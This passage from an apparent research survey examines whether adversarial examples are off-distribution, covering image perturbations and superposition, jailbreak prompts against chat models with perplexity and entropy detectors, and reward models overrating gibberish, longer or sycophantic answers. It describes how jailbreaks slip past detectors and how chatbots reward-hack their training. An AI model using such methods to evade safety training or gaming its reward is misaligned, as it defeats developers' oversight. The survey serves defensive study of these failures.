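|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

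His perturbations fool the attacked network almost every time but teach a new network almost nothing about natural images. The new network instead learns to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Even with the usual attack at 8/255, it follows the visible content more often than the perturbation, unlike in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. The usual perturbations therefore contain useful features, but a network also has many nearby errors that do not depend on those features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these errors "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to irregular blind spots in one particular set of weights.

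Nakkiran describes the gradient as the sum of a feature component along the image manifold and a random component that leaves it, and says that his attack is meant to follow only the random one. He did not measure distances to the manifold, but another of his experiments shows that a bug need not be off-distribution. He trained a ResNet18 to distinguish all-white from all-black images. Each pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1, had random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value on this task. But after the network had learned 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per value was enough to flip nearly every answer. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

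A change of 0.01 moves only about 5% of the pixel values outside the noise range. An attacker who left those values unchanged would produce an image with the same density as any other in its class, and could probably still cause the error. Whether a perturbation is a feature is therefore a separate question from whether the resulting image is off-distribution. The attacked frog may combine natural features in an unnatural way. Nakkiran's white square may be a natural image that the network misclassifies because it memorised wrong labels.

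### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. They created robust and non-robust datasets by matching the responses of supervised networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained new networks on them with three methods that do not use labels. The methods were contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image, and training a diffusion model. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues' results, from supervised training alone, correspond to ratios of 0.854 and 0.823.

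Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. They compared them with backdoors, which are meaningless patterns planted in training images so that a network associates them with a label. But a backdoor works only on images that contain the planted pattern, whereas the networks trained on attacked images also work on clean ones. A method that doesn't use labels is also unlikely to learn a faint pattern when the image has much more prominent content. In the non-robust dataset, that content comes mostly from the unrelated starting image and doesn't help predict the label. The experiment therefore shows that these features matter mainly to networks trained to predict labels, but it doesn't show that the features are absent from natural images.

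The division between robust and non-robust features may also be less sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features capture. These parts look meaningless on their own but are related to content that people recognise. The paper distinguishes these features from dataset artefacts, which predict the label independently of any robust feature.

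### Why perturbations transfer between networks

If two networks learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of data, a perturbation that flips these features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the images relabelled with the next class. Adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on clean images. Nakkiran's perturbations are consistent with this pattern, since they don't transfer and networks trained on them don't learn to classify clean images. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture is the same. This suggests that the features a network learns matter more for transfer than its architecture.

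In 2023, Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, offered an alternative explanation based on shared geometry. They describe a classifier as the product of two parts. One tells the classes apart, and the other depends only on the distance d from the data manifold:

φ = (r − d) / (r + d).

On the manifold, d is zero and φ is 1, so φ has no effect. With r = 0.1, φ falls to 1/3 at a distance of 0.05, to 0 at 0.1 and to −0.2 at 0.15. Once φ is negative, a two-class classifier gives the opposite answer. Chen and Liu prove that if two networks have the same φ, adversarial examples for one also fool the other wherever both have learned to separate the classes, even if one is inaccurate on other inputs. This fits earlier evidence that attacks made on inaccurate networks can transfer.

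The model may also explain why transfer often fails. Where the manifold bends sharply, a point pushed off one part may stay within r of another. Chen and Liu prove that every natural input has an off-manifold adversarial example if r is small enough relative to the manifold's curvature.

The theorem shows that shared geometry could be enough for transfer, but the model assumes that geometry and does not explain how networks come to share it. The model also overstates the harm from random noise. Noise moves an image about as far from the manifold as an attack of the same length does, so in the model it should flip the answer just as reliably. With several classes, a negative φ reverses their ranking and the network outputs whichever class had ranked last, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer it gives. Yet the usual attack in Nakkiran's experiment made a new network give the attacker's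 chosen wrong answer in 52.1% or 82.5% of cases. Shared features explain this much better than shared distance from a manifold does.

### Features stored in overlapping directions

Recent work looks for the explanation inside the network. Researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. Superposition is the storage of more features than that in directions that overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, then the network reads the strength of feature j as

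aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because a natural image activates only a few features. For example, suppose 100 features each overlap with "truck" by either +0.1 or −0.1. If five of them are fully active and the signs of their overlaps are random, they typically shift the "truck" reading by about 0.22. An attacker can instead change all 100 features by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the reading. The reading then rises by 1, as much as if the truck feature were fully active.

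*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that networks learn thresholds that suppress the usual amount of interference, and that an attack pushes interference above these thresholds. Unwanted activations can then pass to the next layer and cause more interference there.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on an artificial task. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total, so the researchers can recompute it after every attack. A linear network had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes, and still reached over 95% accuracy. If W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_A and w_B are the directions in which the network reads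 classes A and B, then the best attack from A to B is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_B − w_A).

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to their overlap with the two readings. Its cosine similarity to the perturbations that the usual attack finds was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, and the usual attack follows the gradient by design.

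The transfer result is more informative about the cause. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as networks arranged their features more similarly. Stevinson and colleagues also found that correlations in the data influence this arrangement, which would explain why networks trained on similar data share errors. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

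The evidence from image classifiers is more indirect. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and compared attacks with the overlaps between the output classes. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the attacks matched the overlaps more closely as the layer became narrower, but the analysis did not identify the features in earlier layers. The survey also reports that vulnerability has a correlation of about 0.99 with an estimate of the number of features per dimension, and that this estimate decreases with adversarial training. The correlation alone cannot establish which causes the other.

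Superposition and non-robust features are different explanations, but both may apply to the same perturbation. An attack through interference activates features in combinations that natural images never produce, and most of these features may be unrelated to the target class. A new network would not learn to recognise dogs in natural images from such a pattern alone. But the best attack in the formula also directly adds evidence for the target class, and the network could learn from that evidence.

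### Effects on people

If perturbations contain patterns that occur in natural images, human vision may respond to some of them. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations designed to fool several networks also made people less accurate when they saw each image for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked people which of two altered versions of a photograph looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

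Gaziv and colleagues, also in 2023, found much larger effects with adversarially trained networks. Small perturbations made with ordinary networks hardly changed which objects people reported seeing, but perturbations within the same size limit made with robust networks often did. This fits the distinction between robust and non-robust features, since an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use. But an image no longer counts as an adversarial example once the perturbation changes what most people see.

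## Are adversarial prompts to language models outside natural text?

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Most research on adversarial examples for these models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks are unreadable strings of tokens, and others are ordinary English.

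An attacker can change a pixel value by one step out of 255, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so limiting the number of changes does not preserve meaning in the way that limiting each pixel's change to 8/255 does for a photograph. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) also argued that an attacker has little reason to hide changes to a prompt, because people do not usually check what a chatbot receives. They proposed limiting how much computation the attacker can use, rather than how much the prompt can change.

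Errors are also easier to define for language models. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) judge only the output, so a harmful answer is wrong whatever prompt produced it. Even a meaningless prompt therefore has wrong answers, whereas the data distribution gives no correct label for an image outside it.

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so no string has a probability of exactly zero, and "off-distribution" text can only mean very improbable text. Natural text is still a tiny fraction of all possible strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens. If a model predicts about 20 equally likely tokens at each position in natural text, only about 20¹⁰⁰, or 10¹³⁰, of those strings are typical text. A search that ignores readability will almost certainly end outside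 that set, much as a random change to an image moves it off the data manifold.

### Three reference distributions

Whether a prompt is natural depends on the text it is compared with. One possible comparison is pretraining text, the web pages, books and code from which a model first learns language. Another is the prompts people send to chatbots. A third is safety-training examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and form a far smaller collection than the other two.

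A prompt can be common in one of these collections and missing from another. For example, the pretraining text may contain plenty of a language that the safety-training examples hardly cover. The model then understands a harmful request in that language but may not have learned to refuse it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation, because what a model learns in pretraining carries over to more kinds of input than its safety training does.

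Hu and colleagues give translated and reworded requests as examples. In the abstract, they call the failures these prompts cause "in-distribution", but in the introduction they place the prompts just outside the distribution seen during training. Both descriptions are right, because "in-distribution" refers to natural language and the training distribution is the safety-training set.

### Perplexity

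Most measurements of how natural a prompt is use perplexity. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it as

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · sum over i of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ],

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose that the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/4 and 1/5. Their product is 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5. On average, the scoring model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the perplexity would be about 53.

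The same improbable token raises the perplexity of a longer text much less. In a 40-token text whose other 39 tokens were as predictable as those in the first example, it would raise the perplexity only from 4.5 to about 5.7.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237.38, and misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,044.97. The misspelling raises perplexity far more than "bad" does, even though only "bad" reverses the meaning.

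### Unreadable strings

The first measurements were of machine-optimised prompts. To make one, a program adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. Alon and Kamfonas produced 1,407 of these and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Excluding prompts whose added string the search had not changed, all the machine-optimised prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% were above 1,000.

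High perplexity alone did not reliably identify machine-optimised prompts, because some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A classifier that used both perplexity and length did much better, recognising 355 of the 359 machine-optimised prompts in its test set.

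Jain and colleagues had similar results with five chat models. Their filter flagged any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. It missed at most 1% of the machine-optimised prompts, but it also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked each stretch of ten tokens separately. The search methods of 2023 had trouble finding prompts that were both effective and low in perplexity, whereas Jain and colleagues would expect a search on images to meet both goals quickly.

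*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compares queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with 128 strings machine-optimised to identify a particular model. Perplexity separates these two groups too, almost perfectly. The strings are not attempts to get harmful answers, so high perplexity seems to be characteristic of this kind of search, whatever its purpose.

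The same paper points out that perplexity is the best possible statistic for deciding whether a text came from the scoring model or from choosing tokens at random. If the vocabulary has V tokens, a random string of t tokens has probability 1/Vᵗ, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

t · (log V − log PPL(x)).

For texts of a given length, the ratio depends only on perplexity. This explains why perplexity works so well for detecting gibberish, but it gives no reason to expect that perplexity can be used to distinguish one kind of fluent text from another.

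In the most recent measurement, *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) searched for meaningless 100-token strings, with no readable request, that would draw harmful answers from four older models of about 7 billion parameters. They found some for every model. They then compared each string's perplexity under the model it targeted with the perplexity of 3,000 conversations between people and GPT-4. The strings had higher perplexity, with a clear separation between the two groups even at similar lengths. The gap was larger than the one for strings added to a readable request. Part of the gap may arise because the conversations include GPT-4's answers, and machine-written text tends to be predictable.

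This is good evidence that these particular strings lie far outside natural text. Rando and Vaiter also take the low probabilities as support for the idea that the strings are "natural backdoors", triggers that training created by accident. But they scored each string only by the answer it produced, and nearly all strings of 100 tokens are gibberish, so their search would have returned gibberish even if readable prompts caused failures far more often than gibberish does. Because a search that starts in noise mostly finds noise, Salvatore and colleagues' samples of image space have the same problem.

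### Fluent adversarial prompts

People have written jailbreaks in ordinary English since the first chatbots. Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of 79 of these prompts and found it similar to that of regular text. Their classifier recognised nearly every machine-optimised prompt but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found the same with newer models. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A perplexity test flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

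The figure of 3,000 overstates the evidence because it counts the same 100 texts across six models and five settings of the test, and a text that looks ordinary in one case will usually look ordinary in the others. Pratap and colleagues also define the prompts they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so the result follows partly from the definition. They state that the prompts' perplexities are at or below those of benign text, but their main text gives no values for either group. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence in place, so the prompts were not adversarial examples for those models. The study does show that fluent prompts still cause failures in some recent models, and that perplexity does not reveal these prompts.

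Jailbreaks written in natural English may still be rare among the things that people ask chatbots. They resemble the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A, except that people write them to fool a model.

### Prompts sampled from a model of text

Adversarial prompts can also come from a model of natural text, without anyone composing them. Novels, news reports and forum posts all contain passages in which harmful content follows something else. A model that has learned the probabilities of whole documents has therefore also learned, at least roughly, what kind of text tends to come before such content. In symbols, if q(x, y) is the probability that a prompt x and a response y occur together, then

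q(x | y) = q(x, y) / q(y)

is the probability of the prompt given the response. Prompts drawn from this distribution should read like ordinary text, because ordinary text is what the model learned.

Safety training changes how a chat model responds, but it covers only a limited set of prompts. On other prompts, the model may still continue the text as it learned to in pretraining. A natural prompt that causes this is an adversarial example. Sampling can find such prompts even if they are rare. If one in 1,000 sampled prompts causes a failure, a set of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one such prompt.

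*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports that prompts sampled from a language model that represents prompts and responses together had perplexities comparable to those of two collections of benign prompts. The same prompts caused failures in several chat models, although the sampling used no information about those models.

These sampled prompts are the closest text equivalent of on-manifold adversarial examples. A text model replaces the generative image models used by Stutz and colleagues, and the correct behaviour stays fixed because a harmful answer is always wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a sampled prompt does not start from an input that the target model handles correctly, and because a text model, like an image model, only approximates the natural distribution. Comparable perplexity is evidence that the samples are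 close to natural text, but they could still differ in ways that perplexity does not measure.

#### Two kinds of failure

Hu and colleagues use this idea to divide adversarial prompts into two kinds. Data-specific prompts tend to be followed by harmful text in natural language, so they should work on many models trained on similar data. Model-specific prompts are followed by harmful text far more often in one model's output than in natural language, and they generally fail on other models. The division resembles the one between Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, which many image networks share, and Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool a single network. In Hu and colleagues' tests, sampled prompts transferred to five other models much more often than machine-optimised strings did.

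They then trained a chat model, Llama 3 8B, to resist each kind. Perturbation training shifts the lists of numbers that represent a prompt's tokens to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The shifted numbers generally don't match any token in the vocabulary, so text generally couldn't produce them. The other method trains the model on 1,600 sampled prompts. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which each type of prompt succeeded. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

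| Training | Machine-optimised strings | Random character changes | Sampled prompts | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 66% |
| Perturbations only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 46% |
| Sampled prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 54% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 46% |

Perturbation training removes almost all the failures on garbled text and hardly any of those on natural text. Training on sampled prompts removes most of the failures on natural text and few of those on garbled text, although it halves the success of machine-optimised strings. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with pixel attacks and generated images. The failures on natural text therefore seem largely separate from the failures outside it.

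Some of the improvement comes from refusing more requests of every kind, as the last column shows. More frequent refusal does not explain the difference between perturbation training and the combined method, because both models answered 46% of the harmless requests. But the test and training prompts came from the same sampling method, so the protection may be weaker against natural prompts from other sources.

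When Hu and colleagues raised the number of sampled training prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of sampled prompts fell from 54% to 22%. This fits mismatched generalisation, in which the model fails because its safety training never included such prompts. It also matches the result on rendered letters, where more training data removed on-manifold errors. A prompt can therefore be ordinary text and still succeed because it lies outside the distribution of the safety training data.

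In another experiment, they trained one model on the 16 most effective sampled prompts per request and another on the 16 least effective. With both models adjusted to answer harmless requests equally often, the first resisted 78% of attacks and the second 39%. They conclude that prompts outside the "high-likelihood manifold of natural attacks" contribute little to robustness. But they selected the prompts by how readily each one produced a harmful response, which doesn't measure how natural its wording was. The experiment therefore shows only that training on effective prompts works better than training on ineffective ones.

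They also prove that robustness to sampled prompts carries over to natural ones if the two distributions are close enough. Suppose the loss is at most M in absolute value, and the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts differ by at most ε on average over harmful responses. Then the expected losses differ by at most 2Mε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2. But nobody can measure ε, because the natural distribution is unknown.

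### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity depends on the scoring model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable. One reason is that models split text into tokens differently. If two models both give a text a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20, its perplexity is 100 under the first and 10 under the second. Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000 for GPT-2 therefore can't be assumed to suit another model.

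A low perplexity also doesn't mean that anyone is likely to write the text. Alon and Kamfonas set aside some prompts that ended in a row of 20 exclamation marks, because nobody had shown that these affected chat models. The prompts had perplexities below 18, compared with 136.60 for "This film is good", because exclamation marks are easy to predict once a row has begun. Likelihood tests on images have the same weakness.

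Even for readable text, perplexity averages over tokens and is a poor measure of how often people write a certain kind of prompt. A long, elaborate jailbreak can have the same perplexity as a long customer complaint, even if the jailbreak is thousands of times rarer in a chatbot's traffic. To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to count such prompts in real user conversations.

Other signals may separate some fluent prompts from benign ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, acknowledge that fluent machine-optimised prompts can match benign ones in overall perplexity. They measure entropy instead, which is the model's uncertainty before it sees the next token:

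H = −sum over tokens v of p(v) · log p(v).

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. The detector uses the entropies of the developer's fixed instructions as a baseline and raises an alarm only if the entropy of the user's text stays above it for long enough, so a brief spike has little effect.

They suggest that the signal arises because an optimiser has more tokens that keep the prompt fluent where entropy is high. If so, the detector picks up a trace of the optimiser, which there is no reason to expect in prompts that people wrote. Entropy and perplexity both come from the model's next-token predictions, so a fluent adversarial prompt could look normal by both measures and still produce unusual activations. As with images, unusual activations could mean either that the prompt is rare or that it has already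 disrupted the model's processing. Comparing it with rare but harmless prompts would help to tell which.

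## Are the answers that fool a reward model outside its training data?

A reward model also takes text as input, but it outputs a score. An adversarial example for a reward model is an overrated answer, one that scores higher than an answer people would judge better. Researchers call it reward hacking when a chatbot's training raises the score in this way without improving the answers. Whether overrated answers lie outside the reward model's training data depends on what those data contain and what the model learns from them.

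### Training on pairs of answers

Developers typically take two answers to the same prompt from an early version of the chatbot and ask people which is better. Let R(x, y) be the reward model's score for the answer y to the prompt x, with y₊ the answer people preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. The standard loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

loss = −log σ(R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

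σ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer y₊, and the loss is small when that probability is high. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing. Scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable. Training also teaches the model only about the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ. Most reward models calculate the score by multiplying a list of activations h by a list of weights w and adding up the results. For one pair, gradient descent changes w in proportion to

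[1 − σ(R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋))] · (h₊ − h₋),

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two answers. If every answer in the data has normal punctuation, the activations that register punctuation hardly differ within a pair, and their weights stay close to their initial values. The linear classifier with 999 unused inputs had the same problem. The comparison is only approximate, because training also changes the rest of the network, which starts out as a language model and already represents a great deal about text.

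A reward model is trained on prompts paired with answers, so an ordinary, well-written answer can lie outside the training distribution if it answers a different question from the one in the prompt.

### Gibberish with high scores

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that some overrated answers are off-distribution. They tested two public reward models, one based on the language model Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. For 100 prompts, they compared answers by GPT-5, strings of 2,048 random tokens, and gibberish that a search had optimised for a high score. They ran two versions of the search.

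| Answers | Llama-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised gibberish, version 1 | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, version 2 | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

For example, one prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63 on the Llama-based model, while a string of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75. The average gap between version 2 and GPT-5 on that model is 26.3 points. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap of that size into a predicted probability of about 4 in a trillion that people would prefer GPT-5's answer.

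The random strings also lie far outside the training data, yet they score about 21 points below GPT-5's answers. Before optimisation, the strings in version 2 averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model. Being outside the distribution is therefore not enough to get a high score. The high scores are in rare regions that only a search is likely to find. Similarly, random noise had almost no effect on the digit classifiers of 2013, but inputs found by searching for errors fooled them.

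Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure is not a trivial off-distribution effect. They are right in that the reward models do not overrate unfamiliar text in general. But the result is also compatible with training leaving scores outside the training data unconstrained, so that most happen to be low and a few very high.

For version 1 on the Llama-based model, removing the last 256 tokens lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7. The high scores seem to depend on the whole string rather than on many small cues adding up, since in that case the score should have risen steadily with length. However, the search scored only complete strings, so it did not select for strings that also score well when shortened.

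The search did not keep the strings close to natural text, whereas developers usually penalise a chatbot during training for moving far from its starting point. The experiment therefore shows that such regions exist, but not how often ordinary training would reach them.

### Answers on which reward models disagree

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for overrated answers closer to what a chatbot might write. They used disagreement between reward models as a sign that an answer is off-distribution. Two models trained on the same preferences from different random seeds should give similar scores where the data determine the score, but may differ elsewhere. They searched for answers that the target model scored above average and a second model scored as low as possible, and kept an answer only if the disagreement was more than 1.96 standard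 deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

In a controlled test, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judgement so they could calculate the quality of every answer. For every test prompt, the search found an answer that the target reward model scored above average and the larger model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the answers from the search, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, where it gives almost no information about which ones are good. The design explains part of the stronger correlation. The search keeps the target's score high, so disagreement grows as the second model's score falls, and the second model had learned from the same larger model that measured quality.

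Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the target model scored the attacking answer higher but the judge preferred the other one. Four people judged 50 examples for each method.

| Reward model | Judged by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
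| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

The language models used as judges may have been fooled too, which could explain the 24%. Each reward model had its own weakness, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all to the others. In the controlled test, the second model had seen the same data in a different order and still gave these answers low scores, so training on that data does not always produce the target's error. Nakkiran's perturbations similarly fooled one image network but not others trained on the same images. The three large models may also disagree because of differences in their training data.

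This method cannot estimate what share of overrated answers are off-distribution, because it searches only for answers on which the models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss answers that every reward model overrates. When they instead trained a chatbot against each large reward model for three times the optimal time, people agreed that the reward model had overrated the chatbot's answer in only 18% to 24% of cases. In the controlled test, many such answers were still good and had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

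### Outliers inside the reward model

Researchers can also measure departure by comparing a reward model's internal representations of answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training encourages the model to keep only information that predicts people's choices in this list. They measured the Mahalanobis distance D of each new answer's list from the lists for the starting chatbot's answers, as some detectors do for adversarial images.

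If the starting answers have a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value for each answer, and the researchers flagged answers with a p-value below 0.01. This threshold should then flag about one in a hundred of the starting answers by chance.

They trained chatbots based on four language models and asked GPT-4 to identify reward-hacked answers. Those answers were much farther from the starting answers than the chatbots' other answers, which stayed close. The pattern held across fifteen datasets.

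Two parts of the method limit how far this result generalizes. GPT-4 checked for known kinds of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text, so it could have missed subtler kinds. Miao and colleagues also removed the most unusual starting answers before calculating p-values, to make the rest more nearly Gaussian. This narrowed the reference set, so the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers.

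How well reward-hacked answers separate from others also depends on the representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers did not reliably indicate reward hacking in a standard reward model, which lacks the compression, and their earlier paper, *InfoRM* (2024), had also reported only a weak correlation in such models. But an answer's place in the training distribution does not depend on which reward model scores it. The compressed representation may separate reward-hacked answers because it encodes what is wrong with them, even if similar answers occur in the training data.

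The measurements compare reward-hacked answers with the starting chatbot's answers, which differ from the reward model's training data. An unnecessary refusal, for example, may be unlike the chatbot's usual answers but similar to many that people compared to produce the training data. The measurements are therefore good evidence that reward-hacked answers as a group differ from the starting chatbot's answers, but weaker evidence that each one lies outside the training data.

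### Preferences learned from the data

Many known biases involve features that are common in the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style-related biases, including preferences for longer answers and for more paragraphs. Miao and colleagues trace the length bias to human raters, who often favour more detailed answers.

The Bradley-Terry loss turns such a tendency into a fixed bonus. Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good but differ in length, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the longer answer scores higher by

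ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Training on a million more pairs of the same kind would only make the reward model's estimate of this bonus more precise. The bonus causes errors on ordinary answers, and even a reward model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would make them.

Length is a partly valid cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and argues that this explains part of the correlation between length and score. It also cites evidence that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model. Length resembles the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images, because it predicts people's choices in the data but a chatbot can increase it without improving the answer.

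Reward models also tend to favour agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions in which the user suggests an answer. It measured how often a model that had judged a question correctly switched to the user's suggestion. The rate ranged from 21.9% to 55.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 11.7% to 86.9% across all four sets of questions. The questions and answers are in plain English, and users often state an opinion in their prompts.

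According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models also give an otherwise identical answer a higher score when it states higher confidence, and they can score a confident wrong answer above a cautious correct one.

These observations alone do not prove that the preferences come from the training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested this by adding flattering phrases to part of a preference dataset as a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred answer. The standard reward model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples of the methods compared, particularly when the researchers had altered much of the data. Because the researchers controlled the phrases, this is good causal evidence that a reward model can learn such a bias from its training pairs.

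### Matched pairs with one flaw

Longer or more flattering answers often differ from better ones in several ways at once. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *HARVE* with RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers average 1% more words than the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from an existing set of general questions.

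Liu and colleagues tested eight public reward models on 967 of the pairs. The models failed to score the good answer higher in 15.9% to 32.5% of cases, while guessing would fail in 50%. The table gives the error rates for seven of the flaws, averaged across the eight models.

| Flaw | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out appropriate legal caveats | 22.9% | 78.6% | 40.0% |
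| Leaves out part of a legal test | 21.4% | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 9.7% | 55.2% | 33.5% |
| Cites invented sources | 1.6% | 66.1% | 23.2% |
| Adapts the reasoning to the user's wishes | 1.4% | 48.6% | 16.2% |
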